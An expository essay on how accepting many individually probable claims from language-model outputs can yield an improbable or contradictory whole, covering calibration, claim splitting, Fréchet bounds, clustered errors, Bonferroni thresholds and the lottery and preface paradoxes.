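# Accepting Many Probable AI Claims Together: Why the Whole Can Be Improbable or Contradictory

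## Claims, confidence and acceptance above a threshold

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually answer a question with many statements. The reader, or a program that takes the answer as input, has to decide which statements to rely on. A natural policy is to rely on every statement that looks probable enough, but the statements can be improbable as a whole even when each one is very probable. Some such sets even contradict themselves, as in the lottery and preface paradoxes, which philosophers have debated since the 1960s.

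Suppose an investor asks a model for a report on a company. The report contains 100 claims about things such as the year of founding, last year's revenue, the names of the directors and the state of a lawsuit. Each claim is true with probability 0.98. The investor accepts any claim with a probability of at least 0.95, so they accept all 100.

A *claim* here is a single true-or-false statement in a model's output, including a step in an argument. *Confidence* is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a model or checker assigns to a claim being true. The investor follows a *threshold rule*, accepting a claim exactly when its probability is at least some fixed number below 1. Philosophers call this rule the Lockean thesis, and engineers build it into software. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to break its answer into claims, give each a confidence, and keep only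 those at or above a chosen threshold. In their biography example, the model gives an unverified date a confidence of 0.3, so any threshold above 0.3 removes the date.

The rule uses probabilities, but software provides only confidence ratings. *Calibration* connects the two. A model is calibrated if 98% of the claims it rates 0.98 are true, and likewise for every other rating. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model that always answers with confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though nobody can tell in advance which answers are right. So calibration describes a large population of claims. It doesn't determine whether the errors are spread out or occur together, which matters a great deal to someone who accepts 100 claims from one report.

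### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a number is to ask for it. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a typical procedure: show the model the question and its own full answer, request a score from 0 to 100, and divide by 100. This needs nothing except text, so it works with any chatbot. (Hedging words such as "probably" are a looser version of the same signal, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) maps them to probabilities too.)

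The confidence numbers that models state tend to be too high. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Rewording the request can help, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompting alone does not consistently remove the overconfidence. A model may also use only a handful of values, so raising the threshold slightly can reject a large block of answers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) gets a finer scale by using the probability the model assigned to each digit it could have written. In one case, reaching 98% accuracy on the remaining answers required rejecting 28.1% of answers with the finer scale and 39.7% with the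 stated numbers.

That trick uses a second source of confidence, token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of that exact wording. Longer texts get smaller products, so researchers often take the *T*-th root for a text of *T* tokens. The result still depends on the wording, although a model could phrase the same fact in many ways. A method called P(True) avoids this problem by asking the model whether its answer is true or false, and using the probability of the token for "true".

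Another option is to ask the same question many times and count how many of the answers contain the claim. Or a separate verifier, perhaps a second model with web search, can score the claim. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, allow for a weighted average of the last two:

confidence = α × (share of sampled answers that contain the claim) + (1 − α) × (verification score)

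They choose the weight α separately for each model, then rescale the scores using claims they already know to be true or false. They write that a confidence of 0.85 should then mean about a 15% chance of error in accepting the claim.

These sources of confidence are not interchangeable. Earlier studies disagree on whether stated numbers or token probabilities are better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the result can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same. Calibration also depends on the subject. With the older model GPT-4o, Abbasli and colleagues found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.006 on a set of trivia questions and 0.412 on questions about popular misconceptions. A score of 0.98 from the same pipeline can therefore be almost exactly right on one topic and very unreliable on another.

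Developers have mostly not published calibration figures recently. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. It is therefore generous to assume that the investor's 0.98 is calibrated, but this assumption ensures that any problems with the 100 claims are not due to bad confidence scores.

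### Splitting a text into claims

The number 100 also depends on how the text is split into claims, which is usually done by another model. Abbasli and colleagues instruct their model to produce claims of at most 15 words that make sense on their own, with names in place of pronouns. Models do this well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand. One claim misstated the response it came from, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

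The harder problem is that the same text can be faithfully split into claims in several ways. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a two-sentence text saying that France is located in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. One existing tool splits this into four small claims (the location, the population, the year of the figure and the exclusion), while another keeps the two sentences. If only the year is wrong, the text is 75% true by the first split and 50% true by the second.

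Repetition also changes the count. A splitter may extract "played for Corinthians" twice from a sentence about Ronaldo winning two trophies while at the club Corinthians, turning three pieces of information into four units. Liu and colleagues merge the duplicates before computing a score. *TriQua* attaches details such as the year to the main statement as qualifiers, checks them in that context, and counts each one separately.

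These differences appear in published scores. FActScore, a widely used measure, is the share of a text's small claims that a reference such as Wikipedia supports. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) split the same set of biographies into claims using several methods and found that both the number of claims and the FActScore changed with the method.

Splitting a text into small claims can also hide an error completely. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes up two men named Dick Hanley, an American football figure and a swimmer. Wikipedia supports every small claim, so the paragraph scores 100%. The paragraph falsely suggests that all of it happened to one man, but none of the small claims contains that suggestion. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a partial remedy, which is to check each small fact again alongside the full original claim and pass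 the claim only if all its facts pass.

Under the threshold rule, splitting a text into smaller claims can get more of it accepted without making any of it more likely to be true. If a long claim has two halves, each with probability 0.97, and their errors are independent, the whole claim has a probability of about 0.94. It fails the investor's threshold of 0.95, but both halves pass when the splitter separates them.

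### What "98% accurate" can mean

If someone calls the investor's report 98% accurate, they could mean any of three quantities.

- **The share of true claims.** On average, over many such reports, 98% of the claims are true. A particular report may do better or worse.
- **The expected number of errors.** Each claim contributes an uncertainty of 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, and 100 × 0.02 = 2. Averages add up whether or not the errors have anything to do with one another, so the answer is two under any form of dependence.
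- **The chance of no error at all.** The 0.98s don't settle this one. It is about 13% if the errors are independent, and it can be higher or lower if they are not.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines two error rates that can differ widely: the percentage of all claims with a factual error, and the percentage of responses with at least one major factual error. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers four earlier models with web access. In it, the model o3 had 12.7% of its claims wrong and a major error in 22.0% of its responses, with 7.7 correct claims per response. If the 12.7% pools all the claims together, o3 averaged about 1.1 wrong claims per response, yet 78% of its responses had no major error. Some of the errors must have been minor, and some probably occurred together in the same responses, but the chart doesn't separate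 the two explanations. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were wrong and 4.8% of responses had a major error, with 7.2 correct claims per response.

The error rate per claim and the share of responses containing an error can also change by different amounts. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI compared the model with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but responses contained an error only 3% less often, because the newer model made more claims per response. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) uses the stricter, per-response measure. It reports that 93.9% of answers had no errors when the model could search the web, and notes that error rates per claim are far lower because most responses contain many claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) uses both rates, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)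 counts whether a response contains any error.

Which quantity matters depends on what the reader does with the text. Someone who looks up one fact in an encyclopedia needs the share of true claims, because the other 99 entries don't affect the one they came for. An editor planning corrections needs the expected number of errors, and so does anyone whose losses grow in proportion to the number of mistakes. The chance of no error matters when a single mistake spoils the whole: a mathematical proof, a sworn statement, a dosing schedule, or a court filing in which one invented precedent can discredit the lawyer. The investor might need any of the three. Two errors are tolerable in general background on the company, but if the loan contract requires every statement in the report to be true, only the chance of no error is useful.

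### Lists, chains and plans

The company report is a *list* of separate facts, so a wrong founding year doesn't make the revenue figure wrong. But the errors may still share a cause. If the model has confused two companies with similar names, many of the claims will be false together.

In a *chain*, such as a 100-line derivation, later steps rest on earlier ones. If line 12 is false, line 13 may follow from it and still be unsupported. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that an overconfident error early in a model's reasoning often leads to a wrong final answer, and that measuring calibration only on the final answer misses the errors in between. An early error doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, because the model can correct the error or reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A chain also makes the confidence numbers ambiguous. A 0.98 on line 13 could be the probability that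 the line is true, or the probability that it follows *if* lines 1 to 12 are right. Someone checking a proof line by line would naturally use the second reading, and the two probabilities can differ widely by line 100.

A *plan* consists of actions, and it reaches its goal only if all the necessary ones succeed. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, might move a company's records to a new database in 100 steps, each with its own claim that "this step will succeed". As with the proof, one failure can ruin the plan, but actions also have effects in the world. A failed step may allow a second try, or it may delete the only copy of the data.

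### What it means to accept a claim

Accepting a claim means more than having high confidence in it. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, which dates from the 1980s, reserves the word "acceptance" for adding a statement to one's stock of knowledge and using it as a premise or as evidence for further conclusions. The reasoning that follows leaves out the statement's probability. For example, the investor's memo to the bank reads "revenue grew and the lawsuit is over, so the company can carry the loan", without mentioning the 0.98.

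Programs do this even more readily than people. When one model plans a task and another carries it out, the second usually receives the first one's text without the probabilities behind it. Developers can pass the numbers along, and Liu and Wang's system prints the confidence beside each claim it keeps. This clearly helps, but whoever receives 100 claims with 100 numbers still has to work out what they imply together.

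Kyburg grants that a person or machine could in principle accept nothing and instead keep a probability below 1 on every factual statement and every combination of statements. For 100 claims there are 2^100 combinations of true and false, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros, so nobody will do this in full. Kyburg's own argument for acceptance is mostly from practice. Engineers take the strength of a material as given when they design a part, and scientists take it as given that a measurement is off by no more than a stated amount, although either statement could be false. Kyburg suggests that such a widespread habit probably has a good reason behind it.

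The better argument, to my mind's eye of a working engineer at least, is about stakes.

If no bet someone faces risks more than about 10 times what it could win, a probability above 0.9 leads to the same choices as certainty, and keeping track of the exact probability doesn't help. This is also why the threshold should depend on the stakes. An investor with more to lose should require a probability above 0.95.

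Kyburg warns that after you accept a claim, later calculations can leave out your doubt about it. Suppose you are 99% sure that a coin lands heads between 48% and 52% of the time, and you accept that it does. The chance of 12 heads in a row is then at most 0.52^12, or about 1 in 2,600. Betting against it at 1,000 to 1 is less safe than that figure suggests, because the figure leaves out the 1 in 100 chance that the coin's rate is outside that range. The investor's memo can rest on up to 100 accepted premises, and the doubt of 0.02 about each one no longer appears anywhere.

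## How probable the whole is when only the parts are rated

The investor's 100 ratings of 0.98 give only a range for the chance that the report has no errors, and with 100 claims that range is very wide.

### The range of possible answers

The whole report can't be more probable than its least probable claim, since that claim has to be true for everything to be true. This gives the top of the range. For the bottom, add up the uncertainties and subtract the sum from 1. This is the worst case, in which no two errors ever fall in the same report, so each error spoils a report that would otherwise have been clean. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet. If the claims have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and uncertainties u₁ to uₙ, then

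max(0, 1 − (u₁ + … + uₙ)) ≤ P(all n claims are true) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains the bounds with two broken matches in a matchbox. The box has length 1, and the matches have lengths 0.9 and 0.8. End to end they would measure 1.7, so inside the box they must overlap by at least 0.7, and they can overlap by at most 0.8, the length of the shorter match. If the lengths stand for the probabilities of two claims, the overlap is the probability that both are true.

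The investor's uncertainties add up to 2, so the joint probability can be anything from 0 to 0.98. It is 0.98 if 98 reports in 100 are entirely right and the other two are entirely wrong, for example because the model looked up the wrong company. It is 0 if every report contains exactly two errors, which fall equally often on each claim. Each claim is true 98% of the time in both cases, so checking calibration can't distinguish them.

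| Claims, each at 0.98 | Lowest joint probability | If errors are independent | Highest joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 98% |
| 25 | 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 50 | 0% | 36% | 98% |
| 100 | 0% | 13% | 98% |

With two claims, the investor can ignore the question of dependence. With 50 or more, it decides almost everything.

### The product rule and its conditions

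The 13% is 0.98 raised to the 100th power. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the conditions for this calculation. Each of N steps must fail independently with probability ε, and the final answer must be correct if and only if every step is correct. The probability of a correct final answer is then (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN).

The second expression is useful because εN is the expected number of errors. With two expected errors, the probability that every claim is true is about e^(−2), or 13.5%, and 1,000 claims with a probability of 0.998 each give the same figure. Making each claim ten times less likely to be wrong doesn't raise that figure if the report also contains ten times as many claims.

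Either condition can fail, since models sometimes correct a bad step and steps often share a cause of failure. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* shows the effect of dependence with a plan of two steps, each of which succeeds with probability 1/2. Multiplying the probabilities gives 1/4, but the plan succeeds half the time if both steps need the same coin to land heads, and never if the first needs heads and the second needs tails.

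### When errors cluster

Suppose that in nine reports out of ten the model has found the right company, and each claim is true with probability 0.995. In the remaining one it has partly confused two companies with similar names, and each claim is true with probability 0.845. Within each kind of report the errors are independent. The investor can't tell which kind they have, so their probability for any one claim is still

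0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.845 = 0.98

but the chance of no error in the whole report is

0.9 × 0.995^100 + 0.1 × 0.845^100 ≈ 0.55

This is about four times the figure for independent errors. The expected number of errors is still two, but most of them fall in the bad reports, which average 15.5 errors each. About 61% of the good reports are flawless. Even weak dependence can have this effect, since the correlation between the truth of any two claims here is only about 0.1.

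Clustering also makes one mistake a reason to doubt the other 99 claims, which it would not be if errors were independent. If the investor finds a false revenue figure, there is a 78% chance that the report is a bad one. The chance that any other given claim is false rises from 2% to 12%, so the investor should expect about 12 more errors.

The example's numbers are invented, but similar dependence does occur. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) finds that, on most of its tasks, a claim's chance of being correct varies with the share of earlier claims that were correct.

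### The chain rule

There is a way to multiply probabilities that needs no assumption about dependence. In the chain rule, each factor is the probability of a claim *given that all the earlier claims are true*:

P(all true) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ given C₁) × … × P(Cₙ given C₁, …, Cₙ₋₁)

In the example with two kinds of report, the first factor is 0.98 and the second is 0.982. By the 20th claim the factor is 0.994, because a report whose first 19 claims are all true is probably one of the good ones. The factor ends up at about 0.995, and the product of all 100 factors is 55%.

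The chain rule also gives an exact condition for when clustering helps. Hold the individual probabilities fixed. If every claim is at least as likely to be true after a run of true claims as it is overall, then every factor is at least as large as the claim's own probability, and the joint probability is at least the simple product. Positive association in this sense can only raise it. (For three or more claims, checking pairs is not enough. Suppose all three claims are false in 40% of reports, and exactly one is false in the other 60%, each equally often. Each claim is true 40% of the time and each pair 20% of the time, which is more than 0.4 × 0.4, yet the three are never true together.)

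Some papers say that clustering can instead make a fully correct output less likely. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, a study of AI in industrial settings, warn that the chance of such an output can be lower than the product when errors cluster, since one wrong assumption may ruin everything that depends on it. They start from ten items at 0.9 each, for which the product is about 35%. If there is also a 10% chance that the model misreads the task and gets all ten wrong, the chance of a flawless output falls to 31%. But the accuracy of each item also falls, from 0.9 to 0.81, and 0.81^10 is only 12%. The risk of misreading makes a flawless output less likely because it lowers each item's accuracy. At that lower accuracy, a flawless output is more likely with clustered errors than with independent ones.

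Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, distinguishes two effects in a chain of five decisions about value added tax. The chain's accuracy is higher than the product of the five decisions' accuracies when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and it can be lower when errors are spread across different cases.

In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) try to get the factors of the chain rule directly from a second model. This model rates each claim on the assumption that all the earlier ones are correct, and their method favours answers whose ratings multiply to at least a threshold value. If the ratings were calibrated in this conditional sense, their product would be the probability that the whole answer is right. They concede that real ratings are far from calibrated in this way and that such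 strong calibration is generally unattainable, so they fit the threshold to answers that have already been checked.

### What a conclusion inherits from its premises

Often the investor needs only a conclusion they draw from the report to be true, not the whole report. The uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The philosopher Ernest Adams built a theory of such cases on this theorem. According to *Logic and Probability* (2013), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patrick Suppes was the first to prove it, in 1966.

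The proof has two steps. First, by the lower Fréchet bound, the uncertainty of "all the premises are true" is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Second, the conclusion is true whenever all the premises are, so it is at least as probable as the premises together. In Edgington's example, a student reads that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture, sees Bright hurrying away, and concludes that it will be Dullard. If each of the two premises is at least 99% probable, the conclusion is at least 98% probable.

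The theorem applies only when the premises guarantee the conclusion. Edgington gives two examples. If Mary has a 90% chance of getting a higher test mark than John, and John has an 80% chance of getting a higher mark than Sue, then Mary has at least a 70% chance of getting a higher mark than Sue. If "gets a higher mark" is replaced with "beats at tennis", that minimum no longer follows, because John can lose to Mary and beat Sue while Sue beats Mary. An investor who reasons from "revenue grew" to "the company can carry the loan" usually needs more premises to guarantee the conclusion, and each added premise has its own uncertainty.

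When each of the investor's premises has a probability of 0.98, a conclusion from two of them is guaranteed to be at least 96% probable, and a conclusion from ten at least 80%. With 50 premises, the guarantee falls to zero. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion depends on all of them, no better general guarantee exists, because the premises could be related in a way that makes the conclusion's probability exactly that low. The guarantee can therefore be improved only by learning something about how the premises depend on each other or by using an argument that still works without one of them.

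In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine (1975) worked out how much the second option helps. They look for the smallest groups of premises whose removal would break the argument. A premise's uncertainty counts in full if removing that premise alone breaks the argument, for half if the smallest such group containing it has two members, and so on. The uncertainty of a premise in no such group counts for nothing.

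*Logic and Probability* gives an example that uses letters, replaced here with the investor's subject matter. The premises are "the lawsuit is over" (uncertainty 1/11), "revenue grew" (2/11), "costs fell" (2/11) and "the office moved" (4/11). The conclusion is that the lawsuit is over and that either revenue grew or costs fell. Adding the premises' uncertainties gives an upper bound of 9/11 on the conclusion's uncertainty, which is almost useless. But the conclusion follows without the premise about the office, and with only one of the two premises about money. Weighting the uncertainties by 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0 therefore lowers the bound to 3/11.

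This also explains why people can trust statistics from unreliable data. Adams and Levine consider a survey with 1,000 items, each with an uncertainty of 0.02, and the conclusion that more than 900 items are true. The conclusion fails only if at least 100 items are false. Since the expected number of false items is 20, the probability of this is at most 20%, however the items depend on one another. The same uncertainties don't guarantee any positive probability that all 1,000 items are true.

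By the same reasoning, the investor has at most a 20% chance of seeing ten or more errors in 100 claims. If errors are independent, the chance is about 1 in 29,000. In the example with two kinds of report, it is nearly 10%, because most of the bad reports have ten or more errors. Clustering therefore makes both flawless and terrible reports more likely, so an investor who can tolerate a few errors may well prefer that they be spread out.

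Independence can matter even more when premises support one another. Adams and Levine consider ten items and, for each of the 45 pairs, a statement that the two are identical. If each statement has an uncertainty of 0.1, the conclusion that all ten are identical could still have an uncertainty of 0.5. But if the statements are reports with independent errors, and every way of grouping the items was equally likely beforehand, the conclusion's uncertainty is about 0.02, even if each report is right only two-thirds of the time. Adams and Levine call such arguments "deceptively deductive" because they are valid, but people's confidence in them comes from an assumption about how errors arise.

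A model's own confidence numbers may not obey the laws of probability, so they need a further allowance. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends the sum to a chain of n steps, each using the previous result and at most m additional premises, each with uncertainty at most ε. If the model's confidence in a conclusion can fall short of the theorem's minimum by up to d at each step, the uncertainty grows by at most n(mε + d) over the chain. For example, if the starting claim is at 0.98 and each of 20 steps has one new premise at 0.99 and a shortfall of at most 0.005, the final uncertainty can be as high as 0.02 + 20 × (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.32.

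### A threshold that protects the whole set

The sum of uncertainties tells the investor how strict to be. Suppose they want at most a probability δ of any error among n claims. It is enough that the uncertainties add up to no more than δ, and this holds if each is at most δ/n. The threshold is therefore

1 − δ/n

For 100 claims and a total risk of at most 5%, the threshold for each claim is 1 − 0.05/100 = 0.9995. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. The investor's original threshold of 0.95 would guarantee that limit on risk only for a single claim.

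Assuming that errors are independent, instead of allowing for the worst possible dependence, lowers the threshold only slightly, to about 0.99949. The threshold falls substantially only if errors cluster strongly. If all 100 claims were certain to be true or false together, 0.95 would be enough. Methods that fit the threshold to data can take advantage of any clustering.

Because the threshold depends on n, the investor can't judge a claim without knowing how many others they will accept. A claim with a probability of 0.9995 is good enough in a report of 100 claims but not in a report of 200. This threshold does prevent someone from getting a rejected claim accepted by splitting it in half, because the uncertainties of the halves add up to at least the uncertainty of the original. The investor can also divide the total risk unevenly, for example by allowing 0.003 for each of ten hard claims,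 such as those about the lawsuit, and sharing the remaining 0.02 among the other 90.

The harder problem is checking whether a confidence of 0.9995 is accurate. If it is, about one claim in 2,000 will be wrong. Even if errors are independent, it would take about 6,000 such claims, checked without finding an error, to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low. Models whose confidence is limited to whole numbers from 0 to 100 can't express the threshold, which is 99.95 on that scale.

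### Easy questions with sixteen chances to fail

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much a high score shrinks when every answer has to be right. Their test has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times. For each question, they used the six results to calculate the probability that four randomly chosen runs are all correct, and then multiplied the four probabilities in each family. The product estimates the chance that a model gets all 16 answers in a family right. One wrong answer in six runs cuts the score for a question to a third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four runs leave out the wrong answer.

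The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

Still, 86% is much better than the product rule would suggest. Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time on a single try, and 0.956^16 is about 49%, but its actual score was 80.5%. Most of the difference comes from repeats of the same question. Four independent tries would all succeed about 84% of the time, but the model got all four right 93.8% of the time because it tended to get a given question right every time or wrong every time. The variants within a family behaved almost independently, since 0.938^4 is 77.4%, about three points below the actual score.

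These scores probably understate the models' reliability on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from questions that it got right only some of the time. Asking again can reveal that a model's answers are inconsistent, but a user who sees the same wrong answer six times may become more confident in it.

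## The lottery and the preface: contradictory sets and improbable sets

The investor's 100 claims could all be true, even if that is unlikely. In some other sets, each claim is very probable but the claims cannot all be true together. The usual example is a lottery.

Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox at a meeting in 1959 and published it in a book in 1961. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, quotes a later version, in which a fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. Ticket 1 will lose with probability 0.999999, so if high probability is ever enough to make a claim acceptable, it seems reasonable to accept that ticket 1 will lose. The same reasoning applies to every other ticket. Together these million claims imply that no ticket will win, but everyone also accepts that one will.

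The contradiction comes from three principles:

- High probability is enough: for some threshold below 1, a person may accept any claim that is at least that probable.
- The conjunction rule: whoever accepts A and accepts B may accept "A and B".
- No known contradictions: nobody may accept a claim that they can see is contradictory.

The principle that high probability is enough lets us accept each of the million claims that a particular ticket will lose. Using the conjunction rule 999,999 times combines these claims into "no ticket will win", and using it once more adds "one ticket will win", which produces an explicit contradiction.

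Any two of the three principles can be held without the third. People who accept only certainties can combine them without reaching a contradiction. People who give up the conjunction rule can accept all million claims without accepting "no ticket will win". One can also keep both of these principles and tolerate the contradiction, but few people do, because in ordinary logic every claim follows from a contradiction.

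Any threshold below 1 fails if the lottery is large enough. For a threshold of 1 − ε, *Probabilistic Acceptance* (Kyburg, 2013, dating from the 1990s) uses a lottery with 1/ε tickets, rounded up, so a threshold of 0.9999 fails with 10,000 tickets. A threshold of 1 avoids this problem, but Kyburg objected that it would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world.

Kyburg responded by giving up the conjunction rule, and he joked that people who insist on it everywhere have "conjunctivitis". Other philosophers keep the rule and require something more than high probability. But Douven and Williamson (2006) argue in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox* that many formal versions of this idea reduce to the trivial claim that probability 1 is enough.

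### Twenty causes of one bug

The same thing can happen in a model's output. Suppose a model lists 20 equally likely causes of a software bug, exactly one of which is to blame. For each cause, the claim that it is not to blame has a probability of 0.95. A debugging tool with a threshold of 0.9 accepts all 20 denials, along with the claim that one of the causes is to blame, even though these 21 claims can't all be true.

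The confidence numbers are perfectly calibrated here, since 19 of the 20 denials are true. Every time, 20 of the 21 accepted claims are true and one is false, so the share of true claims is about 95%, but the chance of no error is zero. If the tool rules out every cause it has denied, it has no possible causes left.

Accepting a probable claim only if it doesn't contradict the claims already accepted keeps the set consistent, but Kyburg points out that the result then depends on the order in which the claims come up. The tool accepts the first 19 denials and has to reject the last one, because the 19 denials and the claim that one cause is to blame together imply that it is cause 20. The accepted set is consistent but has a probability of only 5%, and the tool picks whichever cause was last on the list.

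### How large a contradictory set must be

Very probable claims can contradict one another only if there are enough of them. Take a contradictory set of n claims, each with a probability of at least t. Since they can't all be true, their joint probability is 0. By the lower Fréchet bound, the joint probability is also at least 1 − n(1 − t), so this quantity can't be above 0. Rearranging gives

n ≥ 1/(1 − t)

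If each claim has a probability of at least 0.9, it takes at least 10 claims to produce a contradiction. The minimum rises to 20 claims if each probability is at least 0.95, and to 1,000 if each is at least 0.999. Kyburg derives the same result.

Some contradictory sets are exactly this small. In the debugging example, the first 19 denials together contradict the claim "one of the first 19 causes is to blame", which also has a probability of 0.95. That makes 20 claims, the fewest that can contradict one another when each has a probability of 0.95.

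With n = 2, the formula gives t ≤ 0.5, so two claims can't contradict each other if both have a probability above one half. A program that accepts only claims above 0.5 and compares them two at a time will therefore never find a contradiction if the probabilities are right. If it does find one, such as "revenue rose" and "revenue fell", each rated 0.98, at least one of the ratings must be wrong. Pairwise checking is useful for testing the confidence ratings, but it can't detect a lottery.

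Any 20 of the tool's 21 claims about the bug are logically consistent, so checking all 210 pairs, or groups of three or ten, won't reveal the contradiction. It appears only when someone checks all 21 claims together. Kyburg makes a similar point about large databases, where it is easy to keep out an explicit contradiction but much harder to make sure that all the entries are consistent. Even after someone finds the contradiction, there is no reason to reject one particular denial and keep the other 19.

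Fewer than 50 claims with a probability of 0.98 each can't be contradictory, but the investor has 100. A set of 100 claims can't be contradictory if each has a probability above 0.99. This threshold is much easier to meet than the 0.9995 that limits the risk of any error to 5%, but it guarantees much less. If each of the 100 claims has a probability of 0.991, the chance that they are all true may be as low as 10%.

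### A book that admits its own errors

In 1964 David Makinson, then a graduate student who didn't know of Kyburg's work, noticed an oddity in a textbook on the foundations of mathematics, whose author took responsibility for the errors that must remain in it. The author presumably believed every statement in the main text, yet also believed that at least one was false. These beliefs can't all be true, but the author seems sensible to hold them, especially if readers have found mistakes in earlier books. Makinson published the puzzle in 1965 as the paradox of the preface and concluded that "it is sometimes rational to hold incompatible beliefs".

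Looking back, Makinson describes the two paradoxes as complementary. The lottery casts doubt on the conjunction rule, and the preface on the requirement that a rational person's beliefs be consistent. The preface also shows that the problem doesn't depend on exact probabilities, because the textbook's author can expect a mistake without them.

A long report without such a preface is usually consistent but improbable. If errors are independent, the investor's 100 claims have a 13% chance of all being true, so the probability that the report contains an error is 87%, which is below the investor's threshold of 95%. With 149 claims, that probability passes 95%. An investor who follows the threshold rule then accepts all 149 claims and also the claim that at least one of them is false, so the accepted set is contradictory.

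The chance of a flawless report barely changes at that point, falling from 5.03% with 148 claims to 4.93% with 149. The point also depends on clustering, and in the earlier example with two kinds of report, the accepted set becomes contradictory only at 577 claims.

Kyburg gives an example from scientific measurement. A scientist can be confident that any one measurement is accurate to within three standard deviations, and equally confident that a thousand or so measurements include at least one that isn't. If errors are independent and normally distributed, each measurement has a 99.7% chance of being within that range, and a thousand measurements have a 93% chance of including at least one outside it. The two probabilities are equal at about 2,200 measurements. The scientist can't tell which measurement to throw out, and throwing out all of them would be absurd.

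### Pollock's case for treating them differently

The philosopher John Pollock, who also built an automated reasoning program called OSCAR, thought the two paradoxes need opposite solutions. In his view, nobody should accept that any particular lottery ticket will lose, but a reader may accept everything in a careful book.

In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Pollock (1986) handles the lottery with a principle called *collective defeat*. Suppose someone has equally good reasons for each claim in a set, and the whole set, but no smaller part of it, contradicts something else they have good grounds to believe. If nothing else counts against any of those reasons, they should accept none of the claims. In the debugging example, 19 of the denials and the claim that one cause is responsible imply that the remaining cause is responsible. Pollock holds that an argument is as good as its weakest link,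 so this argument is as good as the original reason for ruling that cause out. The argument and the reason cancel out, and the same happens for every other cause.

The tie depends mostly on the weakest-link principle, which is hard to reconcile with how probabilities combine. Each of the 19 denials has a probability of 0.95, but the conclusion that the remaining cause is to blame has a probability of only 0.05. Anyone who judges arguments by the probability of their conclusions will rate the argument for blaming that cause (0.05) far below the argument against blaming it (0.95), instead of treating the two as tied.

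Pollock (1994) gives another argument, based on betting, in *Justification and Defeat*. Suppose a ticket costs one dollar, has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and pays a billion dollars. The ticket is worth $1,000 on average, so it makes sense to buy it. Yet someone who believed the ticket would definitely lose would have no reason to buy it, however large the payoff. Pollock concludes that this belief can't be justified. Kyburg can answer that people accept claims only for a limited range of stakes. A payoff of a billion to one is far outside any ordinary range, so the buyer should decide by the probabilities instead.

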